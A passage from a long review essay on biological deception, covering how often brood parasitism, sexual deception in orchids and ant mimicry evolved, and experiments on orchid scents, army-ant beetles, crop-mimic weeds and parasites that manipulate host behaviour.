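| Deceptive pollination | Flowering plants | no count; at least 32 families | estimates conflict | Francisco and Ascensão, 2024 |
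| Sexual deception | Orchids | no count; at least 22 genera | not given | Francisco and Ascensão, 2024 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some origins twice. The number of families or genera also can't be used as the number of origins. Several genera of ant-mimicking jumping spiders belong to one group that probably inherited its mimicry from a single ancestor, so 85 genera must represent fewer than 85 origins. A single family can also contain several origins. There is better evidence of independent origins for one kind of floral deception, in which plants attract female flies and beetles by imitating the carrion, dung or fungi where these insects lay their eggs. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2014) note in *The evolution of floral deception in Epipactis veratrifolia (Orchidaceae)* that this evolved separately in several unrelated lineages, including the arum, birthwort, milkweed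 and orchid families.

### Parasites that use stealth or force

Some brood parasites don't deceive their hosts. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick responds as if the chick were its own, which fits functional deception well. A female brood-parasitic bee, by contrast, gets into the nest of a solitary bee, and her young eat the food the host stored for its own offspring. If the host never notices the intruder or her egg, it has not responded to a false signal. Some of these bees may also disguise themselves, but they would count among the 20 origins whether or not they did.

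Other parasites use force. Some ant queens invade a colony, kill its queen and have the remaining workers raise their first brood. Some species then raid neighbouring colonies for more workers. Cini and colleagues list fighting, seizing nests and imitating the host's scent among the traits that social parasites have evolved. A parasite may well fight its way in and then rely on a false scent to keep the workers feeding its young. The workerless ants in the count of 40 mostly leave the host queen alive, so they depend more on being accepted. These ants are manipulators even where they imitate nothing, because their hosts work for another species at the expense of their own colony.

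Brood parasitism can also evolve before deception. The cuckoo catfish of Lake Tanganyika gets its eggs into the mouths of cichlids that brood their own young there. *The ecological and developmental foundations of brood parasitism in a catfish* compares it with related catfish and concludes that large eggs and fast-growing embryos, which its ancestors already had, made brood parasitism possible. Eggs that resemble the host's presumably evolved afterwards. An origin of brood parasitism is therefore not necessarily an origin of deception, and fewer lineages must be deceptive than the 59 that are parasitic, perhaps far fewer among the insects.

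Deceptive flowers and ant mimics are safer cases, because neither works unless the receiver is misled.

### Origins that share preconditions

The forty origins of social parasitism in ants are weaker evidence that it tends to evolve than forty unrelated origins would be, because all of them took place in animals that live in colonies and have workers to raise the young. Dahan and Rabeling examined how many queens the hosts have and showed that many of the origins also took place in lineages that were especially easy to exploit. A parasite can more easily enter a colony that regularly adopts extra queens, and a queen among many can lay eggs that become new queens and males while the others produce the workers.

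In Dahan and Rabeling's data, 42 of the 51 host species (82 per cent) had colonies with several queens, compared with 55 per cent of the 280 non-host species. Closely related ants tend to be alike in both traits, so comparing species directly would be misleading. They instead mapped the traits onto a tree and counted evolutionary events. Lineages with several queens accounted for 33 of the 41 events involving hosts and 45 of the 71 involving non-hosts. If the traits were unrelated, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The evidence is modest, and some species that appear to have one queen may have more in colonies that nobody has examined, but it suggests that the same precondition helped many of the forty lineages.

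Ant parasites also tend to be close relatives of their hosts. A parasite that has only recently split from its host needs the same food and nest conditions and probably responds to many of the same signals, so it has less to evolve than a more distantly related species would. The count for birds has a similar problem, since three of the seven origins are in the cuckoo family. Deceptive flowers share preconditions through the insects that visit them. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that insects preferred some colours and scents before the flowers that now appeal to them existed, so unrelated plants can exploit the same preference. Some orchids were also making useful scent compounds before they became deceptive.

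These origins are still real, since each lineage acquired a trait that its ancestors lacked. But forty origins in ants mainly show that one kind of society is easy to exploit. A handful of origins in groups that have little in common are better evidence about life in general. The cuckoo catfish is a useful comparison with parasitic birds because its ancestors did not care for their young and the birds' ancestors did, yet the catfish study found that the two evolved similar adaptations.

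### Missing cases and conflicting estimates

The number of recorded cases depends partly on how much biologists have looked. Antonson and colleagues found that the more studies biologists had published on a parasitic bird, the more host species they had recorded for it, so the team included research effort in its analysis. The list of known ant mimics has also grown. In *Predation by avian predators may have initiated the evolution of myrmecomorph spiders*, Veselý, Dobrovodský and Fuchs (2021) listed 13 spider families with ant mimics, and four years later Kelly and colleagues listed 16.

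The true number of origins is probably higher than the published one because some cases haven't been discovered, which is why so many counts begin with "at least". But biologists are also more likely to study an orchid that resembles a bee than a plain flower with nectar, so deceptive species are overrepresented in the scientific literature.

The count of seven origins in birds also leaves out cases, because it includes only obligate parasites. Other species build nests and raise young but sometimes lay an egg in another species' nest. Dearborn and colleagues cite a count of about 122 bird species that parasitise other species, including occasional parasites. Of the 34 whose chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, 33 are only occasional parasites. The number of times occasional parasitism evolved is unresolved. Evolutionary trees of living species also miss any lineage that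 became parasitic and then died out.

Thousands of orchid species deceive their pollinators, but the exact number is uncertain. Francisco and Ascensão cite estimates that one third of orchids, or 6,500 to 8,000 species, are deceptive, and that orchids make up about 87 per cent of deceptive plants. Those figures imply 7,500 to 9,200 deceptive plant species in all. Jin and colleagues cite at least 7,500, of which at least two thirds are orchids, so the number of deceptive orchids could be as low as 5,000. *Advances and prospects of orchid research and industrialization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts the orchid family at more than 28,000 species. The estimates of 5,000 to 8,000 deceptive orchids are 18 to 29 per cent of 28,000, which is less than one third.

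Even a single species can be hard to classify. The orchid *Epipactis veratrifolia* imitates the colour and alarm scent of aphids, which attracts hoverflies whose larvae eat aphids. In Israel its flowers contain a little nectar. Jin and colleagues found none in the Eastern Himalayas, but some plants there had real aphids. In April, 65 per cent of the flowering stems had hoverfly eggs and 9 per cent had aphids, so most of the larvae probably starved. A biologist could reasonably record this plant as deceptive, rewarding or a mix of both, and the choice would change where an origin of deception appears on the evolutionary tree.

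### How rare deceivers are

About 100 of more than 10,000 bird species, or 1 per cent, are obligate brood parasites. There are 96 species of workerless ant parasites, while Cini and colleagues put the number of social ant, bee and wasp species at over 14,000. Most flowering plants reward their visitors with something useful, such as nectar, pollen or oils. Among these groups, bees are the main exception to this rarity, with a higher proportion of brood parasites than any other animal group of similar size.

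Brood parasites do not seem to form new species faster than their relatives. In the 2023 survey, Sless and colleagues compared parasitic lineages with their closest non-parasitic relatives. The results were mixed, but overall parasitism had either no effect on the number of species or a slightly negative one. This fits the frequency dependence that game theory predicts but does not prove it, because the need for living hosts would limit parasites anyway.

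Nobody can count exactly how many lineages could have evolved deception, but for birds the number must be large, because almost every bird lives near others whose nests it could use. Only seven known lineages have come to depend on doing this. Even so, nearly 17 per cent of bird species serve as hosts to brood parasites.

### From deception back to reward, and from good mimicry to poor

Lineages can also lose deception. Jin and colleagues cite several studies in which plants switched repeatedly between deceiving and rewarding their pollinators, sometimes within a single genus. In the orchid genus *Disa*, some nectarless lineages evolved nectar. The change seems to have occurred inside the cells without requiring any change in the flower's visible form, so a botanist judging by appearance alone could miss both the deception and its loss.

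Plants do not always evolve in both directions between rewarding pollinators and deceiving them. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of the orchid genus *Epidendrum* in which nectar changed in only one direction. The study treated food deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Whether a plant returns to rewarding its visitors may depend on how easily its pollinators learn to avoid empty flowers and how much of its ability to make nectar it has kept. Together, *Disa* and *Epidendrum* show that deception can be either temporary or lasting.

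Mimicry can also become less exact. Many ant mimics are not very convincing, and one explanation is that they are still improving. Kelly and colleagues tested this in two groups of spiders that evolved ant mimicry independently. They scored 204 jumping spiders and 91 sac spiders on nine features, such as thin legs, a long body and narrow "waists", and averaged each spider's scores. They counted spiders below 0.15 as non-mimics and those at 0.30 or above as accurate mimics. The accurate mimics included 127 jumping spiders but only one sac spider.

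The trees supported part of the explanation. Accurate mimics generally descended from less accurate ones, acquiring ant-like features step by step. But spiders had gained and lost accurate mimicry several times, so not every lineage ended up with it. Kelly and colleagues then fitted models in which a spider's score drifts at random while selection pulls it toward an optimum. In each short interval the score *x* changes by α × (θ − *x*) plus a random amount, where θ is the optimum and α is the strength of the pull. These models fitted better than random drift alone. When they used a model that allowed for several optima, they found only one in each group, between 0.15 and 0.18 for the jumping spiders and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the sac spiders.

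Resembling an ant too closely probably has drawbacks. A narrow abdomen leaves less room for eggs, and a pinched front section may interfere with jumping and leave less space for the brain. A rough likeness may also be enough to deter predators. Veselý and colleagues found that great tits attacked one kind of inaccurate mimic about as rarely as they attacked ants, although they ate nearly all the mimics they did attack.

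However, the result depends heavily on the model and the scoring. The average jumping spider in the sample scored 0.31, almost twice the estimated optimum, so most of these spiders are not where the model predicts selection should take them. The optimum for sac spiders lies at the edge of the range that Kelly and colleagues classed as no mimicry. They scored features that human experts consider ant-like, but a bird or a wasp may attend to others, including movement and smell. The repeated losses of accurate mimicry are better supported than the exact position of the optimum, and they are enough to show that selection does not steadily perfect a deception once it has begun.

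## Experiments on deceptive plants, insects and spiders

Any count of deceptive lineages depends on evidence that the trait deceives another organism. Resemblance to the human eye is a poor guide. An *Ophrys* flower looks rather like a bee to us, but male bees see differently and find females largely by smell. To find out what misleads a receiver, researchers present the suspected cue on its own, count the responses, and compare them with responses to a control that lacks the cue. They also need to show that the sender gains, because an insect's mistake about a flower doesn't always benefit the plant.

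Nearly a century ago, the Australian naturalist Edith Coleman hid *Cryptostylis* orchids from view, and male wasps still found them. She concluded that the flowers attracted the wasps by imitating a scent. Later researchers identified the chemicals in such scents and tested them without the flower.

### The scent of a female bee

Piñeiro Fernández, Byers and colleagues (2019), in *A Phylogenomic Analysis of the Floral Transcriptomes*, explain that each species of *Ophrys* orchid normally attracts males of a single insect species. Where that insect is a solitary bee, the attractants are mostly alkenes, which are carbon chains with one double bond. Alkenes of the same length can differ in where the double bond lies. Alkanes are similar but have no double bond. Both occur in the waxy coatings that stop plants and insects from drying out, but in many solitary bees the female's coating also works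 as a sex pheromone, a chemical signal that attracts males. Because the exact mixture matters, a small change in an orchid's scent can attract a different bee species.

Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, investigated whether orchids made alkenes before they became sexually deceptive or only began when they did. They analysed the wax on the lip, a specialised petal, of one *Ophrys* species and 18 other European orchids, most of which attract insects with food or a false promise of food. They added a more distantly related South African orchid for comparison. Eighteen of the 20 species had alkenes, though some had only traces. Given the evolutionary tree, the simplest explanation was that the common ancestor made alkenes and two species later lost them.

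The ancestors of *Ophrys* probably already made alkenes for their waxy coating, and later evolution changed the quantity and mixture. Biologists call such a trait a preadaptation, meaning that it evolved for one use and later made another possible. The term does not imply that the trait evolved in preparation for the later use.

The quantities support this account. The four European species that male bees pollinate had between 241 and 2,541 nanograms of alkenes on each lip, and none of the other 15 had more than 46. The four also had a greater variety of alkenes. But some of the difference in quantity is due to flower size. *Anacamptis papilionacea*, one of the four, has a lip nine times as large as that of *Neotinea ustulata*, which flies pollinate, but fewer alkenes per square millimetre. Male bees may well respond to the total amount, but measuring flowers cannot establish that.

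It is also unclear when heavy alkene production evolved. Two of the four species belong to *Serapias*. Male bees sleep in *Serapias* flowers, which may also deceive them sexually. *Serapias* and *Ophrys* seem to be close relatives, but the tree does not show exactly how they are related. They may have inherited heavy alkene production from a shared ancestor, in which case the new trait in *Ophrys* would be its dark, patterned lip.

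Piñeiro Fernández and colleagues compared the genes active in the flowers of deceptive *Ophrys* and of *Gymnadenia*, a related genus that offers nectar. They found few differences in the kinds of genes. This fits the idea that deception evolved by reusing existing genetic machinery, though genes of the same kind can differ in where and how strongly they act.

### Synthetic scent on plastic flowers

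In *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025) directly tested how an orchid's chemicals affect an insect. They studied *Cryptostylis ovata*, one of five Australian species in the genus Coleman worked on. All five depend for pollination on males of one wasp species, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, which try to mate with the flowers and sometimes ejaculate.

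The team first cut eight flowers into four parts and put each part on a skewer in the field for three minutes at a time. The tip and centre of the lip drew 4.2 and 3.5 wasps per trial, while the other parts each drew fewer than two. The researchers then compared the chemicals in the attractive parts with those in female wasps. Both contained the alkene 8-tricosene, and the flowers also contained much of a second alkene, 8-pentacosene. The team already knew from earlier work that an acid in the flower made males approach but not land.

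Next, the team put synthetic versions of these chemicals on 3D-printed plastic flowers, which were red like the real flowers and the female wasps. After each three-minute trial, they moved at least ten metres away, because males soon learn to avoid a place where something has fooled them. The table shows how the wasps responded to each mixture.

| Chemicals on the plastic flower | Trials | Approaches without landing | Landings | Landings followed by a mating attempt |
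|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent only | 12 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Acid | 12 | 21 | 1 | none |
| Alkenes | 12 | 12 | 2 | none |
| Acid and alkenes | 18 | 45 | 33 | 27% |
| Aldehydes | 12 | 5 | 1 | none |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 30% |

The plastic flowers with only solvent attracted no wasps, so the model's shape and colour alone could not explain the other responses. The acid seems to attract males from a distance, while other chemicals make them land and try to mate.

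The team tested aldehydes because the alkenes worked only in unnaturally large amounts. In air, an alkene can break at its double bond into smaller molecules called aldehydes, which evaporate more easily. With the acid, about 0.004 milligrams of the aldehyde mixture worked better than 4.5 milligrams of the alkene mixture. The number of wasps varied from day to day, so the fairest comparison uses trials from the same two days. In 19 trials of the alkene mixture, 37 wasps responded and two tried to mate. In 12 trials of the aldehyde mixture, 46 responded and eight tried to mate.

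Phillips and colleagues suggest that the flower makes alkenes that turn into the active aldehydes in the air, as they think happens on the female wasp. This is less certain because they found only two of the three aldehydes in the flowers, in very small amounts, and the plant might make them directly. The samples were also small, and they had to assume that each response within a trial came from a different wasp. The evidence that the scent triggers mating attempts does not depend on how the flower produces it.

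The plant clearly benefits, because *Cryptostylis ovata* cannot pollinate itself without an insect and the wasp is its only pollinator. To carry pollen, the wasp has to back into the flower until the tip of its abdomen touches the column, which holds the pollen.

Deceived males learn to avoid the orchid. In an earlier field study at one of the same sites, 33 per cent of the wasps that landed tried to mate at the first flower they visited, 22 per cent at the second and 11 per cent at the third. About three quarters left the patch after the first visit. The orchid relies heavily on males that have not yet learned to avoid it.

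### A daisy that imitates a fly

Dark spots on the petal-like outer florets of the South African daisy *Gorteria diffusa* deceive males of a small fly. The daisy has 15 forms, all of which depend on the same fly. In some, simple spots make a ring that guides flies to the nectar. In others, more complex spots resemble female flies, and males inspect them or try to mate with them.

Three features produce the strongest resemblance: dark green pigment, small raised cells, and spots on separate florets instead of in a full ring. Forms with all three are strongly deceptive, while forms that lack either the raised cells or the separate placement are only weakly so. Comparing the forms is a little like removing one cue at a time in an experiment, but they may also differ in other ways.

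*Genome Assemblies of the Daisy Gorteria diffusa Elucidate the Molecular-Genomic Basis* (Kellenberger, Delahaie and colleagues, 2026) presents the assembled genomes of a deceptive form of the daisy, a partly deceptive form, and a non-deceptive form with deceptive ancestors. The plant co-opted several of the genes behind the spots from other uses. For example, a gene for transporting iron within cells now helps to colour the spots.

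The team also found a cluster of seven genes that arose through repeated copying of two older genes. The seven genes help switch on a pigment in the spots. All the forms have this pigment, including those that don't deceive, so the duplications cannot have produced the false fly by themselves. As with the alkenes in *Ophrys*, some of the traits involved in the deception also occur in plants that don't use them to deceive.

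Full sexual deception evolved twice within this species and disappeared at least once, all in the last 0.6 to 2.2 million years. The form that lost it has a genome about a third smaller than its deceptive relatives' genomes. But Kellenberger and colleagues found no relationship between genome size and deception across 11 forms, so the smaller genome may be unrelated to the loss.

Neighbouring forms still interbreed, which could break up the combination of features that deception needs, but hybrids grow only in strips a few hundred metres wide. DNA from 490 plants in four of these strips suggested that inversions, which are reversed stretches of chromosome, help keep some forms distinct. Genes inside an inversion tend to be inherited together. Some inversions also separate yellow from orange florets in two forms that show little or no sexual deception, so inversions are not specific to deception.

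### Predators that imitate a mate

Orchids and daisies need their visitors to survive and carry pollen away. A *Photuris* firefly or a bolas spider kills the male it attracts.

Firefly signals are easy to isolate because they consist of light. A *Photinus* male flashes as he flies, and a female of his species answers after a characteristic delay. A person with a small torch can attract the male by flashing after the same delay, which shows that he will approach without seeing or smelling a female. A *Photuris* female imitates the answer of a *Photinus* female.

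*Photuris* females also flash to attract mates of their own species, so an observer cannot tell from an answering flash alone that a female is hunting, and has to see her eat a male of another genus. Unlike an orchid, she produces the false signal only after a suitable victim signals, which fits Mitchell's second level, an inborn act with a trigger.

Bolas spiders use scent to attract prey. Scientific American's *Deception in the Animal Kingdom* describes the magnificent spider of Australia, which hunts at night without a web. It swings a sticky ball on a single line of silk at passing moths, and draws males within reach with a scent that imitates a female moth's pheromone. The sex of the victims supports this explanation, because a scent that imitated food should attract females as well. As with the plastic flowers, the strongest evidence would come from moths that approached the scent when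 no spider was there.

A scent can also prevent recognition by covering up another scent. Young fruit fly larvae eat older or injured larvae but rarely eat fruit fly eggs. According to Scientific American, the ecologist Sunitha Narasimha and her team found that this is because a pheromone from the mother seals the eggs and keeps in the odours that would reveal them. As with camouflage, biologists could disagree about whether this is deception.

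### Beetles inside army ant colonies

Ants recognise members of their colony largely by the chemicals on their bodies, and they attack many intruders. Yet numerous beetles live among army ants. In *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*, Von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2018) studied how two groups of these beetles avoid attack in Costa Rica. Beetles in the first group look like ants and steal the colony's prey, and each species lives with only one species of ant. The second group, *Tetradonia* beetles, look like ordinary beetles, hunt the ants, and often live with several ant species.

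The researchers placed about 100 workers of the army ant *Eciton burchellii* in a box and introduced one test animal at a time. They waited 30 seconds, then counted contacts and attacks for a minute. They tested 46 ant-like beetles and 14 *Tetradonia* beetles. They also tested 10 workers of a related ant species to see how the *E. burchellii* workers treated a stranger.

The foreign ants averaged 23 contacts and six attacks a minute. The ant-like beetles averaged 37 contacts and no attacks. These beetles sought out the ants and often groomed them, and the ants groomed them in return. *Tetradonia* beetles also escaped attack in the box, but averaged only 3.5 contacts because they mostly hid. Counting attacks alone would have made the two kinds of beetle look equally well accepted.

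The researchers then analysed the chemicals on the same animals. Their statistical method could hardly distinguish the ant-like beetles from the larvae and the small and medium workers of the host colony, but it easily identified *Tetradonia*. The ants may accept the beetles because their scents match, but the match could also result from acceptance, since a beetle that constantly touches ants probably picks up their scent. Von Beeren and colleagues point out that proving deception would require changing a beetle's scent and seeing whether the ants then treat it differently. Researchers had already done this with a silverfish that lives with army ants.

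Von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts*, tested 314 animals from 29 species that live with army ants. The ants attacked in only 5 per cent of about 18,000 contacts. A closer chemical match to the ants did not clearly reduce attacks overall, although the researchers had expected it to. Adult *Vatesus* beetles typically scored 93 out of 100 for chemical similarity to their hosts, yet the ants attacked them an average of 14 times in three minutes. The beetles' larvae typically scored only 36, and the ants rarely attacked them.

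Size was a better predictor of attack. The ants attacked only five of the 55 animals with a dry weight under 0.3 milligrams, but 40 of the 51 with a dry weight over 3 milligrams. Body shape also mattered, and the effect of scent seemed to depend on it. For example, the ants rarely attacked ant-like beetles, but those beetles are closely related to one another, so something else they share could explain the result.

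These tests may underestimate the importance of scent. The researchers tested each animal with workers from the colony where they had found it, so it had already been living among those ants. Beetles with a very different scent might never survive in a colony, and the tests would miss them. Still, a close chemical match is not good evidence by itself that a beetle deceives ants.

A beetle's ant-like body may deceive more than one kind of animal. Army ants see poorly, so the beetle's colour is more likely to protect it from birds that follow the ants than to fool the ants themselves. Its shape might mislead ants that feel it with their antennae, as the entomologist Erich Wasmann suggested over a century ago, but the reason for the shape is still unknown.

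### Weeds that resemble crops

A person weeding a rice field can also be the receiver. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that barnyard grass can reduce the grain yield of rice by up to 50 to 70 per cent. Farmers therefore have a strong reason to pull it out, but they can pull out only the plants they recognise. Their weeding gradually produces weeds that resemble the crop, though they want the opposite. This is called crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry.

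*Weed genomics* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 study in which Ye and colleagues looked for genetic traces of this process. Ye's team sequenced 328 barnyard grass plants from China and, among those from rice fields in the Yangtze basin, compared lines that resemble rice with lines that do not. When selection favours a genetic variant, the DNA around it spreads too, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the genome. The team found such patterns at several genes that affect the plant's architecture.

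One of these genes, *LAZY1*, helps control the angle at which side shoots grow. A barnyard grass seedling whose shoots grow at the same angle as rice shoots is harder to spot among the rice. Selection also acted on *LAZY1* when people domesticated rice, so farmers seem to have influenced the same trait in the crop and, unintentionally, in the weed.

The resemblance to rice must be recent by evolutionary standards, because weeding could not favour it until people grew rice. Wu and colleagues estimate that this species of barnyard grass is older, having formed about 300,000 years ago.

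Genomes can show that selection acted on a trait without showing why. A different shoot angle might also help barnyard grass compete for light among closely planted rice. Weeding is the more likely explanation because the weed resembles rice as a seedling, when escaping notice would help it survive to set seed. A direct test would be to hand-weed some plots, leave others unweeded, and compare the weeds after several generations.

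A weed may also resemble a crop because the two are related. Mispan, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative Trait Locus and Haplotype Analyses of Wild and Crop-Mimic Traits*, studied weedy rice in the United States, which belongs to the same species as cultivated rice. They crossed a weedy plant with a cultivated one and used the descendants to identify 14 stretches of DNA that each affected several traits. In these stretches, 30 per cent of the variants in weedy rice resembled those of the cultivated parent, compared with 7 per cent in wild rice. Weedy rice may therefore have inherited much of its likeness to the crop from cultivated plants. The researchers also used "crop-mimic" for traits such as seed number and seed weight, which would not hide a seedling from a weeder.

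Barnyard grass is better evidence of mimicry because it belongs to a different genus from rice. Even so, some of its crop-like traits may come from ancestry rather than mimicry. One variety that now grows as a weed in rice fields has large grains that stay on the plant, and it appears to descend from a barnyard grass that people once grew as a crop.

A simple calculation shows how quickly weeding can change a population. Suppose that a field has 10,000 weed seedlings, of which 100, or 1 per cent, resemble rice. The weeder misses half of these mimics but only a tenth of the other weeds, so mimics survive five times as often. That leaves 50 mimics and 990 other weeds, and mimics are now 4.8 per cent of the survivors. If all the survivors leave equally many seeds and the offspring resemble their parents, the ratio of mimics to other weeds becomes five times as large in each generation. Starting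 from a fraction *p*, the fraction of mimics after *n* generations is

5ⁿ × *p* / (5ⁿ × *p* + 1 − *p*)

Mimics then make up 20 per cent of the weeds after two generations, 56 per cent after three and 86 per cent after four. The weeder removes about 90 per cent of all weeds in the first generation, but with the same skill and effort would remove only 68 per cent once mimics made up 56 per cent. Removing only the weeds that people recognise selects for weeds that they do not recognise, even if no weed can detect the weeder or respond to being weeded.

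Weeding more thoroughly may not stop the mimics' share of the weeds from growing. Suppose the weeder now misses only 2 per cent of the ordinary weeds and 10 per cent of the mimics. Far fewer weeds survive, but mimics still survive five times as often as ordinary weeds, so their share grows just as fast unless the weeder removes every one. To stop the trend, the weeder has to get better at recognising mimics in particular. Real populations would probably change more slowly, because seeds can lie in the soil for years and looking like rice may have disadvantages.

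Herbicides select for different traits, because a chemical can kill a weed whether or not it looks like rice. Huang and colleagues report that barnyard grass around the world has evolved resistance to the major herbicides. In plants from Brazil, Italy and China, researchers found four mutations that protect the weed by altering one enzyme that some herbicides attack.

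## Experiments on parasites and plants that control other animals' behaviour

A healthy gypsy moth caterpillar hides in bark or soil during the day, when birds might eat it, and feeds on leaves at night. A caterpillar dying of a baculovirus climbs to the top of its tree instead. There it dies and liquefies, and rain helps spread millions of virus particles. The virus changes the body that produces the behaviour rather than sending the caterpillar a false signal, so it is a manipulator in the narrow sense, like the parasite that keeps amphipods at the water's surface.

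To test whether a parasite or plant controls an animal's behaviour, researchers remove a gene from the parasite, or give a healthy animal the suspected drug, and see whether the behaviour changes. Plastic flowers and synthetic scents can't test this kind of control.

### The extended phenotype

An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits, such as its colour, size and behaviour. In 1982, Dawkins argued that a gene's effects extend beyond the body that contains it. A beaver's genes influence the shape of its dam, and a parasite's genes can influence what its host does. He called these outside effects the extended phenotype.

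Natural selection can favour such a gene. If a virus gene makes caterpillars climb and die where rain spreads the virus widely, viruses with that gene infect more caterpillars and the gene becomes more common. The caterpillar's genes gain nothing from the climb. Cloutier (2013) reports in *Host manipulation by parasites* that Dawkins describes the host as altered in a direction "hostile to the host's own genes".

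A "gene for" climbing, in this sense, is one whose presence or absence affects whether the host climbs. It need not act directly on the host's brain, and it may have other effects.

### A virus gene and climbing caterpillars

Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, tested a baculovirus gene called *egt*. It encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The team infected caterpillars with six versions of the gypsy moth virus: two natural strains with a working *egt*, two in which the team had disrupted *egt* by inserting an unrelated gene, and two in which it had put *egt* back. Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb.

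Caterpillars infected with natural strains of the virus died high in the bottle, and those infected with strains that had a disrupted *egt* gene died at the bottom. With the gene restored, caterpillars died high up again, so accidental damage elsewhere in the virus cannot explain the result. The infected caterpillars all behaved alike until late in the infection, when those whose virus lacked a working *egt* went back down and the others stayed up until they died.

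A later experiment gave reason to doubt that *egt* makes caterpillars climb. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, infected beet armyworm caterpillars with a different baculovirus and recorded their height twice a day. With the normal virus, caterpillars stayed low for 52 hours, then climbed, and began to die at 67 hours. With a virus that lacked *egt*, they began to die at 43 hours, and almost all were dead before the others started to climb. Caterpillars also died early and low when the virus lacked only the point in *egt* where production of its enzyme starts, so the enzyme matters, not just the stretch of DNA.

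In the beet armyworm, then, *egt* seems to keep the caterpillar alive long enough for something else to make it climb. Han and colleagues suggest that the gene may work indirectly in the gypsy moth too. Gypsy moth caterpillars feed high in the tree and normally go down to moult. If the enzyme prevents moulting, they stay and die where they were feeding.

The gene does not have the same effect in every infection. Masoudi, Joseph and Keyhani (2024), in *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, report that suppressing *egt* reduces climbing in the cotton bollworm. But beet armyworms and cabbage loopers infected with another baculovirus still die high up when the virus lacks *egt*. Infected silkworms also behave the same whether or not the virus has the gene, according to *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*.

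Almost all the baculoviruses that infect moths and butterflies have *egt*, including some that do not need it to make their hosts climb. A likely reason is that the gene blocks moulting, so the caterpillar keeps eating, which may produce more virus. The gene's function may therefore be to prolong feeding, and death high on the plant may be an extra benefit in some hosts. Hoover and colleagues showed convincingly that a virus gene can change where a caterpillar dies, but not that selection favoured the gene for that reason.

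A second virus gene, *ptp*, makes infected caterpillars wander. Van Houte, Ros and colleagues (2012) found that disabling the enzyme it encodes prevents this hyperactivity. Caterpillars infected with a virus that lacks *ptp* can still climb before they die, so wandering and climbing have different causes. Baculoviruses probably acquired both genes from insects, so the genes affected insects' bodies before any virus used them, much as the waxes in *Ophrys* orchids existed before they became scent lures.

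Light often guides infected caterpillars' climbing. Masoudi and colleagues describe experiments in which infected caterpillars of several species died lower in total darkness or when the light came from below, while healthy caterpillars moved about similarly in light and dark. In the cotton bollworm, infection increases the activity of genes for light receptors. Yet infected cabbage loopers climb even in constant darkness, so related viruses seem to cause climbing in different ways.

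### Fungi that make insects climb

Carpenter ants infected with an *Ophiocordyceps* fungus leave the nest, climb a plant, bite into a leaf or twig and die there. After a few days, a stalk grows out of the dead ant and releases spores onto the ants below. According to Masoudi and colleagues, the ants climb and die within a three-hour period, at dawn or later in the morning depending on the species, and they die more often in sunlit places than in shade.

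The fungus spreads through the ant's muscles, which helps to lock its jaws, but does not appear to enter its nervous tissue until the ant is dead. Researchers therefore think that it affects the brain from outside, by secreting chemicals. Some fungal genes are especially active during the final bite, including genes for toxins and for a compound related to aflatrem, which causes tremors. However, nobody has removed these genes to confirm what they do, as Hoover and colleagues did with *egt*. The evidence about what causes the ants' behaviour is therefore weaker than it is for the caterpillars' less elaborate behaviour.

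*Entomophthora muscae*, a fungus that infects flies, grows in the brain while its host is alive. The fly climbs at sunset, its mouthparts stick to the surface, and its wings rise, clearing the way for spores to leave its abdomen. Flies infected in constant darkness did not die at any particular time of day, even though a fly's internal clock keeps running in the dark. This suggests that the fungus has its own clock that sets the time of death, but nobody has conclusively shown that it does.

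After the fungus has manipulated a fly through its nervous system and killed it, the body can deceive other flies with false signals. Male house flies approach females that the fungus has killed, which exposes the males to infection. The fungus may produce attractive chemicals itself or cause the female's body to produce more of its own, and her raised wings may make her look ready to mate.

### Venom, caffeine and drugged ants

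The jewel wasp needs a living cockroach for its larva to eat. It stings the cockroach in the thorax, which briefly paralyses the front legs, and then in the head. Afterwards the cockroach can still stand and walk, but for several days it rarely starts walking on its own. The wasp leads it by an antenna to a burrow, lays an egg on the cockroach's leg and closes the entrance.

Frederic Libersat and colleagues made wasps produce radioactive venom so that they could trace it. After a sting, they found the radioactivity in the cockroach's brain and in a cluster of nerve cells below its gullet. In 2010, Ram Gal and Libersat injected a local anaesthetic into that cluster in cockroaches that had not been stung. These cockroaches walked less, as stung ones do. Silencing one small part of the nervous system reproduces much of the venom's effect, which suggests that the sting does more than make the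 cockroach ill.

Plants can also affect an animal's brain. The nectar of coffee and citrus flowers contains caffeine, usually too little to taste bitter to bees. Geraldine Wright and colleagues (2013) trained honeybees to associate a scent with a sugar solution. A day later, bees whose solution contained caffeine were three times as likely to remember the scent as bees given sugar alone. Caffeine also strengthened the responses of brain cells that bees use to learn scents.

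A better memory might benefit the bee as well as the plant if the flower is worth revisiting, so the memory experiment alone does not show manipulation. Margaret Couvillon and colleagues (2015) tested whether caffeine misleads bees about how good a food source is. They offered honeybees sugar solution with or without a realistic amount of caffeine. With caffeine, bees came back more often and performed more of the dances that direct nestmates to food, and the colony's recruitment to the feeder quadrupled. This showed that the bees overestimated the food, and using a computer model, they predicted that the overestimate could reduce how much honey a colony stored.

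Many caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies give ants a sugary secretion, and the ants defend them against predators. Biologists had generally regarded this as an exchange of food for protection. Masaru Hojo and colleagues (2015) found that ants moved around less after drinking the secretion of a Japanese species, *Narathura japonica*, which would keep them near the caterpillar. The ants also responded more aggressively when the caterpillar pushed out its tentacles. Their brains contained less dopamine, a chemical that helps regulate movement and reward. Ants that ate reserpine, a drug that depletes dopamine, also moved around less.

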